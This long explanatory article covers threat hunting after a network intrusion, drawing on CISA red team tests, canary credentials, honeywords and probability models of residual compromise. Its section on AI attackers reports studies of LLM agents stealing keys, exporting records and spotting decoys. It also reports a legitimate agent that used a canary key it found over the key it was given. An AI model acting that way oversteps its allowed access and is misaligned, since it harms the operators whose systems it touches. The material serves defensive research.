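In July 2025 CISA and the US Coast Guard published an account of a threat hunt at a critical infrastructure organisation, one that provides an essential service such as power, water or transport. The organisation had invited them to find out whether an intruder had been in its network. The hunters searched individual machines, network traffic and industrial control systems for specific techniques and the traces these leave. They found no evidence of malicious activity or of an intruder's presence.

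They had planned their search around MITRE's catalogue of intruders' techniques, but they could not search for everything in the plan. One reason was the organisation's logging, which had several gaps:

- Workstations did not send their Windows event logs to the central log system. The hunters therefore could not check logins on those machines for misuse of local administrator accounts.
- Machines did not record the full text of commands. The logs could show that someone had run an ordinary administration tool, but not what they had used it for, which is often the only difference between an administrator and an intruder.
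- The central system's own records were less comprehensive than the analysis required.
- The logs did not go back far enough for a thorough study of past activity. This was a serious gap, because the organisation had asked whether an intruder *had been* present.

The organisation also had no baseline of normal network behaviour. CISA writes that these gaps hindered the search for intruders using real accounts and tools already installed on a machine. Sophisticated intruders often work this way because it seldom triggers antivirus software or other automatic alerts. The hunters were therefore least able to detect the kind of intruder most likely to have stayed hidden.

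The hunters also found a weakness in the workstations, where the largest gap was. Many workstations shared a few administrator accounts with identical passwords that never expired, and anyone who could open certain scripts on them could read the passwords. The servers did not have this weakness. With the organisation's permission, the hunters used one of the passwords to log in to one workstation and, from there, connect to another. An intruder who opened one of the scripts could have moved between many workstations without leaving any trace in the central logs. Nobody has shown that an intruder did this, but the hunt could not have ruled it out.

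An intruder on the network would also have mattered, because the hunters found that an ordinary user account on an office machine could connect directly to the part of the network that held the industrial control equipment.

The agencies could conclude that they had found no trace of the techniques they could search for, on systems with suitable logs, during the period those logs covered. This is a version of "no activity is seen", with large exceptions. They could not rule out a remaining foothold, and they did not claim to.

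The hunt was still useful because the organisation learned that it should fix its shared passwords and start collecting workstation logs. A second hunt with those logs could establish much more than the first.

### What red teams find out about defenders

Nobody can grade the result of a real hunt, because nobody knows what was there to find. In an exercise, the red team can grade the hunt by comparing its own record of which footholds exist with what the defenders found.

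CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a red team test requested by another critical infrastructure organisation, which lasted about three months. The team first emailed malicious files to employees. A security product stopped the files from working and raised an alert, but nobody read it.

The team then searched the organisation's public systems and found a web shell, a small program that lets someone run commands on a web server remotely. It was there before the team arrived, but the defenders had not known about it. Staff believed it had probably been left by one of the outsiders the organisation had earlier invited to find and report security flaws.

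The organisation knew about the underlying flaw. Its security team had warned managers that the server's software was outdated and insecure, and the managers had accepted the risk. After one of the outside testers broke in through the flaw, the organisation installed a filter to protect the server but configured it only to monitor traffic, not to block it. The organisation had therefore recorded a fix that did not work, and a usable foothold remained on the server.

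The red team used the web shell to get in and reported it at once to its contacts in the organisation. The defenders started to hunt only after CISA followed with a formal notification. They took the website off the public internet but left the server running. A week later they worked out that someone had used the web shell to reach the internal network, and they declared an incident. Over several weeks they cut off much of the red team's access, until the team had implants on only four machines.

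The defenders forced the red team to spend a lot of time rebuilding its access and delayed it from reaching many of the organisation's sensitive systems, but it still reached some of them. Eventually the red team and its contacts agreed that the defenders would stop blocking it and only report what they saw. Although the defenders had known where to start looking and had hunted for weeks, four implants remained, and in a real intrusion nobody would have told them about these.

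Within a week of getting in, the red team had also established persistence on four Linux servers, using a different method on each so that finding one would be less likely to lead to the rest. CISA does not say whether these were the four machines that survived. The two groups may well differ, because the defenders found at least one of the team's methods of persistence and the team kept rebuilding its access. In either case, a hunter who found one method and searched every machine for it could have missed the other three servers.

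The defenders' findings depended heavily on where they had good telemetry. Most of the activity they detected was on Linux machines, and they found it partly by analysing network traffic records. They discovered the team on an important management server because someone was using a powerful key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions. The key was genuine, so a search for known malicious files would not have revealed its misuse. The defenders lacked good account monitoring on the Windows machines and did not notice when the team took over a directory server. The team also stayed undetected for months on some older machines that had no security sensors.

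In the second part of the test, the red team deliberately did things that should have provoked a response. Several of them are signs that responders hope to see during a watch period:

| What the red team did | What the organisation reported |
|---|---|
| Added an account to the group of domain administrators | Nothing at first, because someone had disabled the alert. The alert worked when the organisation enabled it and the team tried again |
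| Created an administrator account on a server | An automatic process removed the account's administrator rights but left the account in place. Nobody detected the activity |
| Connected from a directory server to an outside machine | No response |
| Used an administrator account to move between machines | No response |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a directory server | Security software removed the file |

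A quiet month on this network would have been weak evidence that no intruder was there. The disabled alert is particularly worrying because anyone reading the organisation's list of alerts would have thought it covered new administrator accounts. The red team could not see everything the organisation did in response, so the defenders may have noticed more than they reported.

The civilian agency's defenders did worse, never detecting the red team during the first phase of the test. They had no advance notice. Nadeau (2024) writes that CISA told the agency's security operations centre, which monitors and investigates alerts, about the test roughly five months after it began.

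Once the red team had reached its main goals, it tried to attract the defenders' attention by using a wider range of methods, often less sophisticated ones. One afternoon, a faulty implant sent a continuous stream of traffic totaling 8 GB, which the agency's tools did not classify as unusual. The team also left the system logs intact, so the defenders could have found evidence if they had looked in the right places.

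According to CISA, the agency understood the full extent of the intrusion only after it had analysed logs from individual machines, internal network traffic, outgoing traffic and logins together. Someone who searched only one of these sources might have found nothing, or mistaken part of the intrusion for the whole. A hunt report therefore needs to specify which logs the hunters searched.

The agency also missed an early chance to find the team. Soon after getting in, the team told its contacts that a web server lacked a security patch. The agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and never thoroughly investigated the affected servers. CISA believes an investigation would have found traces of the intrusion and should have led to a full response.

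The red team used the agency's connections with other government organisations to reach a machine belonging to one of them. Even a complete search of the agency's own network would have missed that machine. The team had also stolen keys that would have kept working after the agency changed its passwords.

### Alerts that people dismiss

Better logs would not have solved every problem in these tests, because someone still has to act on what the logs contain. In August 2026 CISA published the results of two tests it had run at the same time, one at a government organisation and the other at a water and wastewater utility. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary by a security body for the water sector, describes the methods as nearly identical, but the defenders responded very differently.

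At the utility, the red team persuaded three employees to click on a malicious link. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that the security staff examined the resulting alerts and isolated the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. CISA then continued the exercise as if the defenders had missed the break-in, and the utility's contacts gave the team access to a machine.

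The team then reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before the defenders detected it again, this time on a machine that guards access to the industrial equipment. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that the team gained full control of the domain at both organisations. The utility's staff were excellent at spotting a break-in at a workstation, but this did not mean they could see everything an intruder did afterwards. A fast response in one part of a network does not show that a quiet log in another part is reliable.

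At the government organisation, the red team moved between machines and into cloud services without anyone stopping it. The security tools had raised alerts, but the red team had gained access to the security staff's email and could see that they were not responding to alerts of low and medium severity. Thousands of false positives, some rated more severe, had hidden the real alerts. CISA also blamed "organizational silos". Paganini reports that the organisation did not know about the breach until CISA told it.

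According to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, the security staff did examine one alert that the red team had caused, but closed it as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the server. The hunter at the example company faced the same problem with the two logins from the test server, and spent a day finding the engineer. A busier analyst might have assumed the logins were harmless and closed them in five minutes. Either way, the report would have shown all 52 results as explained.

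Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security firm Sysdig, credits the utility with good triage and with knowing what normal behaviour looked like. An organisation can't acquire these habits in the week before a hunt. Morin told IT Pro that the difference between the two organisations "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". Both organisations' tools did raise alerts, but most people would call the utility's habits maturity.

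Real intrusions can also pass for false alarms. The US Department of Homeland Security uses the Homeland Security Information Network to share sensitive but unclassified information with other government bodies and private companies. *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that suspicious activity was first detected in mid-to-late May 2026. In early July, *DHS Launches Probe Into HSIN Cyber Incident* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it was still unclear who the intruder was and whether any information had left the system. Edwards relies on unnamed sources, so the details may change.

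A second false-positive ruling can add reassurance if the second reviewer examined the evidence afresh, but it adds almost none if they mainly read the first reviewer's notes.

After an eviction, hunters should begin by reopening the closed alerts from the period of the intrusion. They now know much more about the intruder than the analyst who closed those alerts did, and an alert that once looked harmless may involve an account or server that has since turned out to matter. Hunters can easily overlook these alerts because a hunt is a search for what the alerts missed, so it is natural to start with activity that never caused one.

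### How far the red team results apply elsewhere

CISA published the first of these tests in 2023, and Starks notes that there have been few since. In that test, CISA (2023) reported, its red team gained persistent access to a large critical infrastructure organisation with "a mature cyber posture" and moved between several of its sites.

The organisations are also not a random sample. Most had asked CISA to test them, which suggests they took security more seriously than average or were already worried. CISA then decides which results to publish. Other organisations would learn less about what goes wrong from a test in which the defenders quickly removed every foothold, so the published cases may make defenders look worse than they usually are.

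For these reasons, nobody can use the cases to calculate how often a hunt misses an intruder. But they show that an organisation with security staff and modern tools can go for months without noticing an intruder, even when the evidence is in its logs.

The two tests published in 2026 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, though not an exact one. The red team sent its malicious emails to the government organisation from an internal address. Employees are more likely to trust a message that appears to come from a colleague, so this may have made the first step of the attack easier. The internal address would not explain why the security staff failed to respond to the later alerts.

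A red team also differs from a real intruder in ways that can make it easier to detect. At the civilian agency, the red team preserved the logs, which a spy might have altered. When tests found a dangerous flaw, the red team reported it early, which gave the defenders a hint they would not get from a real intruder. Red teams also finish within months, while an intruder can leave an implant dormant for longer. In these respects, the tests may overestimate what defenders would find in a real intrusion.

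However, professional testers trying to avoid detection are more skilled than many criminals, and a ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands payment. The results are therefore most relevant to organisations that expect a patient and capable intruder. A small company that has dealt with an ordinary criminal can be somewhat more reassured by a hunt that finds nothing, provided the hunters had the logs they needed.

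### What a hunt report must list

A reader can judge a negative result only if the report lists what the hunters looked for, which machines and records they searched, and how far back those records went. The hunter at the example company could set this out in a short table:

| Hypothesis | Records searched | Coverage | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses an administrator account from an ordinary machine | Login records | 60 of 60 servers, 0 of 240 laptops | 1 March to 29 May | 52 logins, all confirmed with their owners |
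| Someone adds an account to the directory | Directory change log | The company's one directory server | 1 March to 29 May | 7 accounts, all matching a request from a manager |
| A mailbox sends copies of its mail outside the company | Current mail settings | All mailboxes | 29 May only | None |
| Someone uses a stolen key to the cloud tenant | Cloud access log | None, because the company had not enabled this log | None | Not tested |

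The last row is probably the most important, because this hunt could not have revealed the copied cloud key. Without that row, a reader will assume that the hunters checked the cloud tenant and found nothing wrong. Hunters may still be tempted to leave such a row out, because an untested hypothesis looks like unfinished work.

The result also applies only to the dates the hunter examined. The hunter checked the mail settings on a single day, so the result does not rule out an intruder who forwarded mail throughout April and then changed the setting back. The login records cover 90 days, but if the intruder first got in six months before the hunt, they cover only the second half of the intrusion.

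For each result that the hunters dismissed, the report should give the reason and name the person who confirmed it. Hunters can dismiss a login once the engineer who runs the server has confirmed it, but they should keep investigating one marked "owner unknown, probably harmless". If the report relies on automatic alerts, it should also state when someone last tested each one by triggering it.

None of this gives a number for the detection probability, which would require a further step such as planting test footholds. But the company's managers can see that they have reasonable evidence about the servers for three months, and none about the laptops or the cloud key. They could sensibly replace every cloud key, start collecting the laptops' logs and hunt again in the summer.

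## What do canary credentials add after an eviction?

Even a hunter with good records may miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. Defenders can avoid this problem with a canary credential, which is a password, key or account with no legitimate use. They don't have to judge whether a login with it looks normal, because nobody should be using it.

Security researchers also call such decoys honeytokens. Han, Kheir and Balzarotti's *Deception Techniques In Computer Security* (2018) traces the concept to Augusto Paes de Barros, who proposed it in 2003. Lance Spitzner then broadened it to any digital resource "whose value lies in the unauthorized use of that resource", and gave fake credentials as one example.

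### How the alarm works

Suppose the example company wants to know whether anyone is still reading files on its main file server. Its responders could do the following:

1. Create an account called svc-archive on the directory server, with no job to do and no access to anything valuable.
2. Write its password into an old-looking maintenance script on the file server. Intruders read such scripts because real ones sometimes contain passwords, as CISA's hunters found at the critical infrastructure organisation.
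3. Set an alert for any attempt to log in as svc-archive, whether or not it succeeds, and send it to someone who will act on it.
4. Log in as svc-archive themselves to check that the alert arrives. In one of CISA's tests, somebody had disabled the alert for new domain administrators.

If the responders plant a different account in each place, an alarm will also show them which file the intruder read.

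An alarm is strong evidence because it has few innocent explanations. An administrator might find the script and try the password out of curiosity, or the company's own security scanner might test every account it can find. Responders can usually rule these out with a few phone calls, which is far less work than investigating every result of a hunt.

Silence is much weaker evidence than an alarm. To set off the alarm, an intruder has to reach the file server and open the script, want another account, believe that the one in the script is real, and try it. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the canary would catch the intruder only 24% of the time. An intruder who only wants the finance director's mail, and already receives copies of it, has no reason to look for passwords, so planting 50 more canaries would not help.

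### Credentials the intruder has already stolen

Responders can also record the credentials they know the intruder took and raise an alarm if anyone tries one after the reset. Juels and Rivest (2013) note in *Honeywords* that many systems already store hashes of ten or more old passwords per user to limit reuse, so some organisations have most of what they need to do this.

The false backup account is the best canary at the example company because no employee has ever used it. The tricked employee's old password would cause more false alarms, but the company could give the employee a new account name and keep an alarm on the old one.

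A retired credential tests for the return of the same intruder more directly than a newly planted canary does. The intruder already has the credential, so they don't need to find it first, and few other people could have it unless the intruder sold or gave it to them. A planted canary might just as easily catch a new intruder or a nosy employee.

Retired credentials can also reveal thefts that the investigation missed. Suppose the company replaces every key in its cloud tenant without knowing that the intruder copied one. If the cloud log records failed attempts, the company could switch it on and set an alarm for all the old keys. For the first few weeks, the alarms would mostly come from forgotten programs still using the old keys. Once the company had fixed those programs, an attempt with an old key would be good evidence that somebody had stolen it.

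An intruder who notices that the company has reset everything may assume the stolen passwords no longer work and never try them. One with a surviving implant may not need them. If nobody tries to log in with the retired credentials, that is therefore some evidence that no intruder is trying to return the same way, but weak evidence about footholds that don't depend on those credentials.

When an alarm does sound, responders need to check where the attempt came from:

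| Credential | Attempt from inside the network | Attempt from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Canary planted after the eviction | Someone is inside and has read the file | Someone has read the file since the eviction and taken the password away |
| Credential stolen before the eviction | Someone is inside and has material from the old intrusion | Someone with material from the old intrusion is trying to get in |

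Only a failed attempt from outside with an old credential is compatible with a successful eviction. Such an attempt is mildly encouraging, since an intruder who still had a way in would have little reason to try an old password. In the other three cases, the responders should reopen the investigation.

### Honeywords

Juels and Rivest proposed putting decoys beside every real password. A login system normally stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who copies the hashes can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, then log in as the user without anyone noticing.

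In the proposed scheme, the file holds *k* hashes for each user. One belongs to the real password and the other *k* − 1 belong to decoys called honeywords. Juels and Rivest recommend *k* = 20. The user knows only the real password. A separate, well-protected computer called the honeychecker stores only the position of the real password in each user's list.

Suppose a user's real password is number 13 in a stored list of 20. A thief recovers all 20 and tries to log in with number 7. The login system matches the password to entry 7 but has no record of which entry is right, so it sends the number to the honeychecker. The honeychecker has 13 on record and raises an alarm. A typing mistake would normally match none of the 20 entries, so the system would just refuse the login.

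A thief who chooses at random picks the real password with probability 1/*k* and a honeyword with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*. For *k* = 20, the chance of catching the thief is 19/20, or 95%. This figure needs several assumptions:

- The thief cannot tell the honeywords from the real password. Juels and Rivest call a list "perfectly flat" if no thief can do better than chance. If the real password is "Liverpool1987" and the others are random strings, most thieves will choose correctly.
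- The thief tries to log in. One who copies the file and never uses it sets off no alarm.
- The thief does not know what the honeychecker has stored. With both the file and the honeychecker's list, a thief can ignore the honeywords, and the company is no better off than it was without the scheme.
- The thief is not still in the system, capturing passwords as users create them.

After an eviction, the responders are still trying to establish whether the last assumption holds. They can use the 95% figure for a thief who left with a copy of the password file, but not for an intruder who may still control the login server.

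The scheme can still be useful when the decoys are imperfect. Juels and Rivest point out that even a 25% chance of catching each guess could expose someone systematically exploiting a stolen file. At that rate, a thief who tried ten accounts would set off at least one alarm about 94% of the time, if the chances were independent.

The same calculation applies to planted keys. If a thief picks one key at random from *m* real keys and *k* canaries, the chance of picking a canary is *k*/(*m* + *k*), according to *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which proposes ways to detect AI agents that leak credentials. With two real keys and eight canaries, that is 80%. The chance can fall sharply if the way the keys are used reveals which ones are real.

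### Tests with professional attackers

Most of the experimental evidence is about decoy machines rather than decoy credentials. In the Tularosa study, professional red teamers each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021). Every copy had 50 real machines, and the copies given to 60 of the participants also had 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. In each condition, the researchers told some participants that there might be deception on the network and did not mention this to the others, which made four groups of 28 to 35 people.

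In the groups with decoys, every participant set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The researchers saw six of them take valuable files, compared with 13 participants in the groups without decoys, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

Among participants who faced decoys, those who had been warned about deception set off their first alert after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. The warned participants also set off more alerts in total. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants went looking for the deception, and conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them.

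That may be right for slowing attackers down, but the results for canary credentials are less encouraging. Only 11 of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, while 22 of the 30 unwarned participants did. Ferguson-Walter (2022), in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*, also reports that 53% of participants with no decoys and no warning tried to use stolen credentials, compared with 25% of those who had both. The decoys may have kept the second group from getting far enough to steal any. But if suspicion made them reluctant to use stolen credentials, a newly evicted intruder could be reluctant too.

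The finding that every participant set off an alert probably won't apply to canary credentials either. A decoy machine can raise an alert as soon as someone scans the network, but a canary credential raises one only if an intruder finds it and uses it. An intruder returning after an eviction may already know which machines are real and not need to scan. The participants also had only one day, no live defenders to worry about and nothing to lose if they were caught.

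*The Moonraker Study* (2020) tested deception on the machines themselves and found that it kept participants from completing a data-theft task. Ferguson-Walter adds that participants spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has studied the use of such tools in a pilot with 121 British organisations and 14 suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. It found that deception could help to uncover hidden compromises, but that the results were not always easy to measure. It also found that suppliers used terms inconsistently, which made it hard for organisations to understand what was on offer. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports a warning that these tools could create a false sense of security. A company whose canaries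 have raised no alerts for six months could easily believe its network is safer than it is.

### Tests with AI attackers

Intruders increasingly use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. An agent may react differently to a decoy than a person would. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten trials without decoys. It failed in all ten trials with each of three decoy arrangements. The difference of two thefts could be chance, but the attacker also aimed about 90% of its commands at the decoys, which is less likely to be chance.

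Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, got a very different result when an easier route was available. He set up a small web service with a page that leaked a real key, and placed decoys elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them all, took the real key and exported the protected records.

He then ran 60 sessions with another model, divided equally between three versions of the service:

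| Version of the service | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Page reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page reveals a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented every theft, so the canary had none left to prevent. But the canary identified the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions, while the version without it produced no such alarm. In the remaining session, the agent read the page with the canary but tried a different, unrecognised key.

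The attackers were small models targeting one artificial service, and Ghifiardi told them where to look in the 60 sessions. So the 19 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often canaries catch intruders. But the comparison suggests that a good place for a canary after an eviction is wherever the intruder found a real credential last time. If the example company's cloud key was in a configuration file, the responders could move the new key elsewhere and leave a canary in the file. An intruder who went back for a fresh key would then find the canary.

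AI agents also weaken the assumption that only intruders use canaries. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the canary it found instead, and lost its access. He recommends treating the use of a canary as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with something easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter defence that moves anyone who uses a canary to a fake copy of the application and never moves them back automatically. The paper acknowledges that this will sometimes trap a legitimate user, and says operators should keep a way to release them. A company whose own staff use AI agents should check what those agents were doing before it treats an alarm as proof of an intruder.

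People often leave bait alone too. In its white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the security firm Horizon3.ai compared 21 AI models with 47 human red teamers. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that the humans took the bait about 37% of the time.

### Intruders who expect a trap

An intruder who knows about the decoys might avoid them. Before the Tularosa study, researchers tested this with a team of three professional attackers, who returned to a working research network four times over about 18 months.

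On its first visit, the attacking team knew nothing about the decoys and aimed 83% of its attacks at them, although only 19% of the machines were decoys. When the attacks failed, team members blamed their typing or their tools. On the second visit, they knew there were decoys but still couldn't identify them. On the third, the researchers falsely told them there were decoys, and they confidently labelled real machines as fake. Before the last visit, the researchers gave them the decoy system's user guide. This time they avoided detection, but only by using slower, older methods and no longer sending traffic across the network.

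Ferguson-Walter counts slowing the intruder as a success because it gives the defenders time to find them. That is true if the defenders are actively searching. But if a company is only waiting for alarms, a slower intruder is worse in one respect, because they are more likely to stay quiet until the watch period is over.

Some intruders may already know how to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues for detecting them, and in 19% without those clues. Intruders can also recognise some canary credentials as fakes without using them, so the alarm doesn't go off.

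Canaries are also hard to keep secret from an intruder who is still inside. In CISA's 2026 test, the red team read the security staff's email and would have seen any message about where to plant them. Responders should therefore plant canaries from rebuilt machines after the eviction, replace any they planted earlier, and keep the list outside the network. An intruder who still has a foothold may see the new ones being planted, so canaries are least reliable against intruders who can see the most of the network.

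Most organisations prefer not to reveal that they use canaries, according to *Cyber Deception in Practice* (2025), a summary of the NCSC's findings, despite evidence that public awareness of deception can disrupt attackers. After an eviction, there is a good case for secrecy. An announcement might discourage the intruder from using stolen passwords, but it would also make a lack of alarms weaker evidence that the intruder has gone, because an intruder who remained would have been warned about the canaries.

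## How much confidence does a period of silence justify?

Suppose the example company has finished evicting the intruders, its hunters have found nothing and its canaries have raised no alarms. To calculate the chance that a foothold survived anyway, its managers need to know how likely survival was before anyone checked and how likely the checks were to reveal a surviving foothold. Responders seldom have good values for either, so the values used here are illustrative.

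### From silence to a probability

Let *q* be the chance, before any checking, that a foothold survived the eviction. If *q* is 0.3, then out of 1,000 companies in the same position, 300 would still have a foothold and 700 would not.

Suppose the detection probability, *D*, is 0.5. The checks reveal the foothold at 150 of the 300 companies that have one and miss it at the other 150. They find nothing at the 700 clean companies, assuming responders investigate and correctly dismiss any false alarm. So 850 companies find nothing, and 150 of them, or about 18%, still have a foothold.

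The same steps work for any values. A share *q*(1 − *D*) of all companies have a foothold and find nothing, and a share 1 − *qD* find nothing for either reason. So, after silence:

chance that a foothold survived = *q*(1 − *D*) / (1 − *qD*)

If *D* is 0.8, the answer falls to about 8%. If *D* is zero, it stays at 30%, because checks that cannot detect anything provide no evidence.

Ecologists use this formula when they have tried to remove an invasive species from an area and can no longer find any. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two islands where managers use poisoned bait against rats. The bait covers all of one island but leaves large gaps on the other. Identical surveys then find no rats on either, but the first island is more likely to be free of them. Similarly, a quiet month justifies more confidence at a company that replaced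 every key than at one that replaced only the keys it knew the intruder had copied.

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how good the checks need to be. According to Ramsey and colleagues, managers who are already 90% sure of success need surveys with a 53% chance of finding a survivor to become 95% sure, and a 91% chance to become 99% sure. The example company starts at only 70%, so its checks would need an 88% chance of finding a remaining intruder to reach 95%, and a 98% chance to reach 99%.

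When the estimated chance of a breach is very low after a period of silence, it is often because the starting estimate was low. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) assumes a 2% chance that a breach is active on any given day and a 90% chance that it would cause an alert. If there is no alert, the chance of a breach falls to 0.21%. With the same alert rates but a starting estimate of 30%, which is more realistic just after a break-in, it would fall only to about 4%. The 90% also refers to particularly telling events, such as someone resetting a password from an unrecognised device. An intruder who causes no such events would be much harder to detect.

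### Why a second hunt may add little

Suppose the company pays for a second hunt with the same detection probability of 0.8, and it also finds nothing. If the two hunts miss footholds independently, both will miss only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). The combined detection probability is 0.96, and the chance that a foothold survived drops from about 8% to 1.7%.

But if the second team searches the same logs for the same things, it will miss the same footholds. The combined detection probability then stays at 0.8 and the chance that an intruder remains at 8%, even though the company has paid for two searches.

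Two hunts can miss the same intruder even if the teams never speak to each other. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a similar problem in software engineering. Some engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would rarely fail together. In experiments, using several versions made systems more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

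Some footholds are also harder to find than others. Suppose half are easy and any competent hunt finds 99% of them, while the other half are hard and each hunt finds 61%. A single hunt still finds 80% on average. But two separate hunts would leave a 3.2% chance that a foothold survived, nearly double the chance if their misses were independent, because almost every foothold the first team missed would be a hard one.

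Security products also tend to lack rules for the same attack techniques. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al.) compared the detection rules of three commercial products with the 191 techniques then in MITRE's catalogue. Each product had rules for roughly half the techniques. Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any product, compared with the roughly 21 expected if the vendors had chosen independently which techniques to cover.

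Many of the uncovered techniques happen outside the victim's network, such as researching the victim before the attack, so it doesn't follow that 28% of footholds are invisible. For persistence, the three products together had rules for 18 of the 19 techniques. However, a rule may catch only some uses of a technique, and Virkud and colleagues found that products covering the same technique did not consistently cover the same threats.

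Some footholds may be invisible to every method the company has. If 10% are, then however many hunts the company commissions, the detection probability cannot exceed 0.9 and the chance that a foothold survived cannot fall below about 4%. To get below that, the company needs a new source of evidence or a way to remove footholds without finding them first, such as rebuilding more servers.

People who estimate detection probabilities in the field face the same question about independence. *Field quantifications of probability of detection and search patterns to form protocols* describes using dogs to find surviving nests of yellow crazy ants. A single assessment of a site has about an 80% chance of finding a nest if the calculation counts only the dog's closest approach. A dog walking several search lines passes near a nest more than once, and counting those passes as independent chances could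 bring the total above 95%. The paper rightly puts "independent" in quotation marks, because a nest that the dog cannot smell on one pass may be just as hard to smell on the next. For the example company, assuming independence would lower the figure from 8% to 2%.

### What waiting adds

During a watch period, the detection probability grows with time, because a surviving intruder has more opportunities to do something that raises an alarm. A simple model of this is:

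*D*(*t*) = (1 − *b*)(1 − e^(−*rt*))

Here *b* is the share of footholds that the monitoring could never reveal, and *r* is the average number of detected actions per day from the rest. If those actions happen at random times, the chance that none occurs in *t* days is e^(−*rt*).

Suppose 10% of footholds are invisible, a surviving intruder acts once every 30 days on average, and the monitoring catches each action with a chance of 0.25. Then *r* is 1/120, or one detected action every four months. With *q* at 0.3, the results are:

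| Days of silence | Detection probability | Chance that a foothold survived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 30 | 20% | 26% |
| 60 | 35% | 22% |
| 90 | 47% | 18% |
| 180 | 70% | 11% |
| 365 | 86% | 6% |

Three months of silence would therefore reduce the chance that an intruder remains from 30% to 18%, which is still too high to call the network clean. If the company improved its monitoring to catch half of an intruder's actions, the chance would fall to 11% in 90 days instead of 180.

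The model also treats *r* as known. Suppose half of the surviving intruders act once a month, as before, and the other half act once every 300 days. After 90 days of silence, the chance that a foothold survived is 24% instead of 18%. The slow intruders account for more than half of the remaining risk, because the silence has mostly ruled out the more active ones. The model fits an implant on a timer even less well.

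### How the number of footholds matters

A clean-up can be very reliable on each task and still fail overall. Suppose the intruder left 20 footholds and the responders have a 95% chance of removing each one. If the removals succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so *q* is about 64%, not 30%. For *q* to be 30%, the responders would need about a 98% chance of removing each foothold.

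Ramsey and colleagues give the same warning about large areas that managers clear one zone at a time. If they declare each of ten zones free of a pest at 95% confidence, the chance that all ten are free is only about 60%. An organisation that declares its offices clean one by one could likewise overestimate the chance that its whole network is clean.

Assuming that the removals succeed or fail independently is pessimistic. If they depend on the same team and tools, they will tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that all of them succeed. The checks are also more likely to find something when more footholds survive. If the checks have an 80% chance of revealing each surviving foothold independently, silence lowers the chance that any foothold survives from 64% to about 19%, which is still more than double the 8% for *q* = 0.3.

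### Where *q* could come from

Ecologists get their starting probability from expert opinion, the record of similar programmes or simulations of the removal. Ramsey and colleagues cite a database of more than 1,550 attempts to remove invasive species from islands, of which 1,081 succeeded. Managers planning a new attempt can look up how often comparable ones worked.

Responders would need a similar record of evictions, including the failures. A response firm might try to use its own history. If someone starts with no opinion about how reliable a method is and then sees it succeed in all *n* attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance that the next attempt will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A firm with ten successes out of ten would put its chance of succeeding next time at 11/12, making *q* about 8%.

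However, a firm knows only that nobody has reported the intruder's return, so some of its ten successes may be failures that nobody has noticed. A wildlife manager has a similar difficulty at first, but surviving rats breed and eventually become obvious, whereas an intruder's foothold may stay hidden indefinitely.

The security literature's habit of assuming an intruder is another bad source. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) points out that models of attack and defence often imply that the defender knows an attacker is there. The paper instead assigns a probability to the attacker's presence, because responding to an attacker who isn't there wastes resources.

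Without a good record, responders should work with a range. If the company's experts put *q* anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6, then silence from checks with a detection probability of 0.8 leaves a 2% to 23% chance that the intruder is still present. Managers may find such a wide range frustrating, but it shows that they would learn more by finding out how thorough the eviction was than by repeating the hunt.

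### Planting footholds to measure *D*

The company can at least measure how likely it is to detect some kinds of foothold. It could ask someone outside the hunting team to plant 30 harmless test footholds and keep a list of them for later removal. The hunters would then search without knowing where the footholds are.

Hunters who find all 30 test footholds may still miss some of the next 30. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding all *n* test footholds is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 10%, they would find all 30 about 4% of the time. A perfect score has a 5% chance when the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

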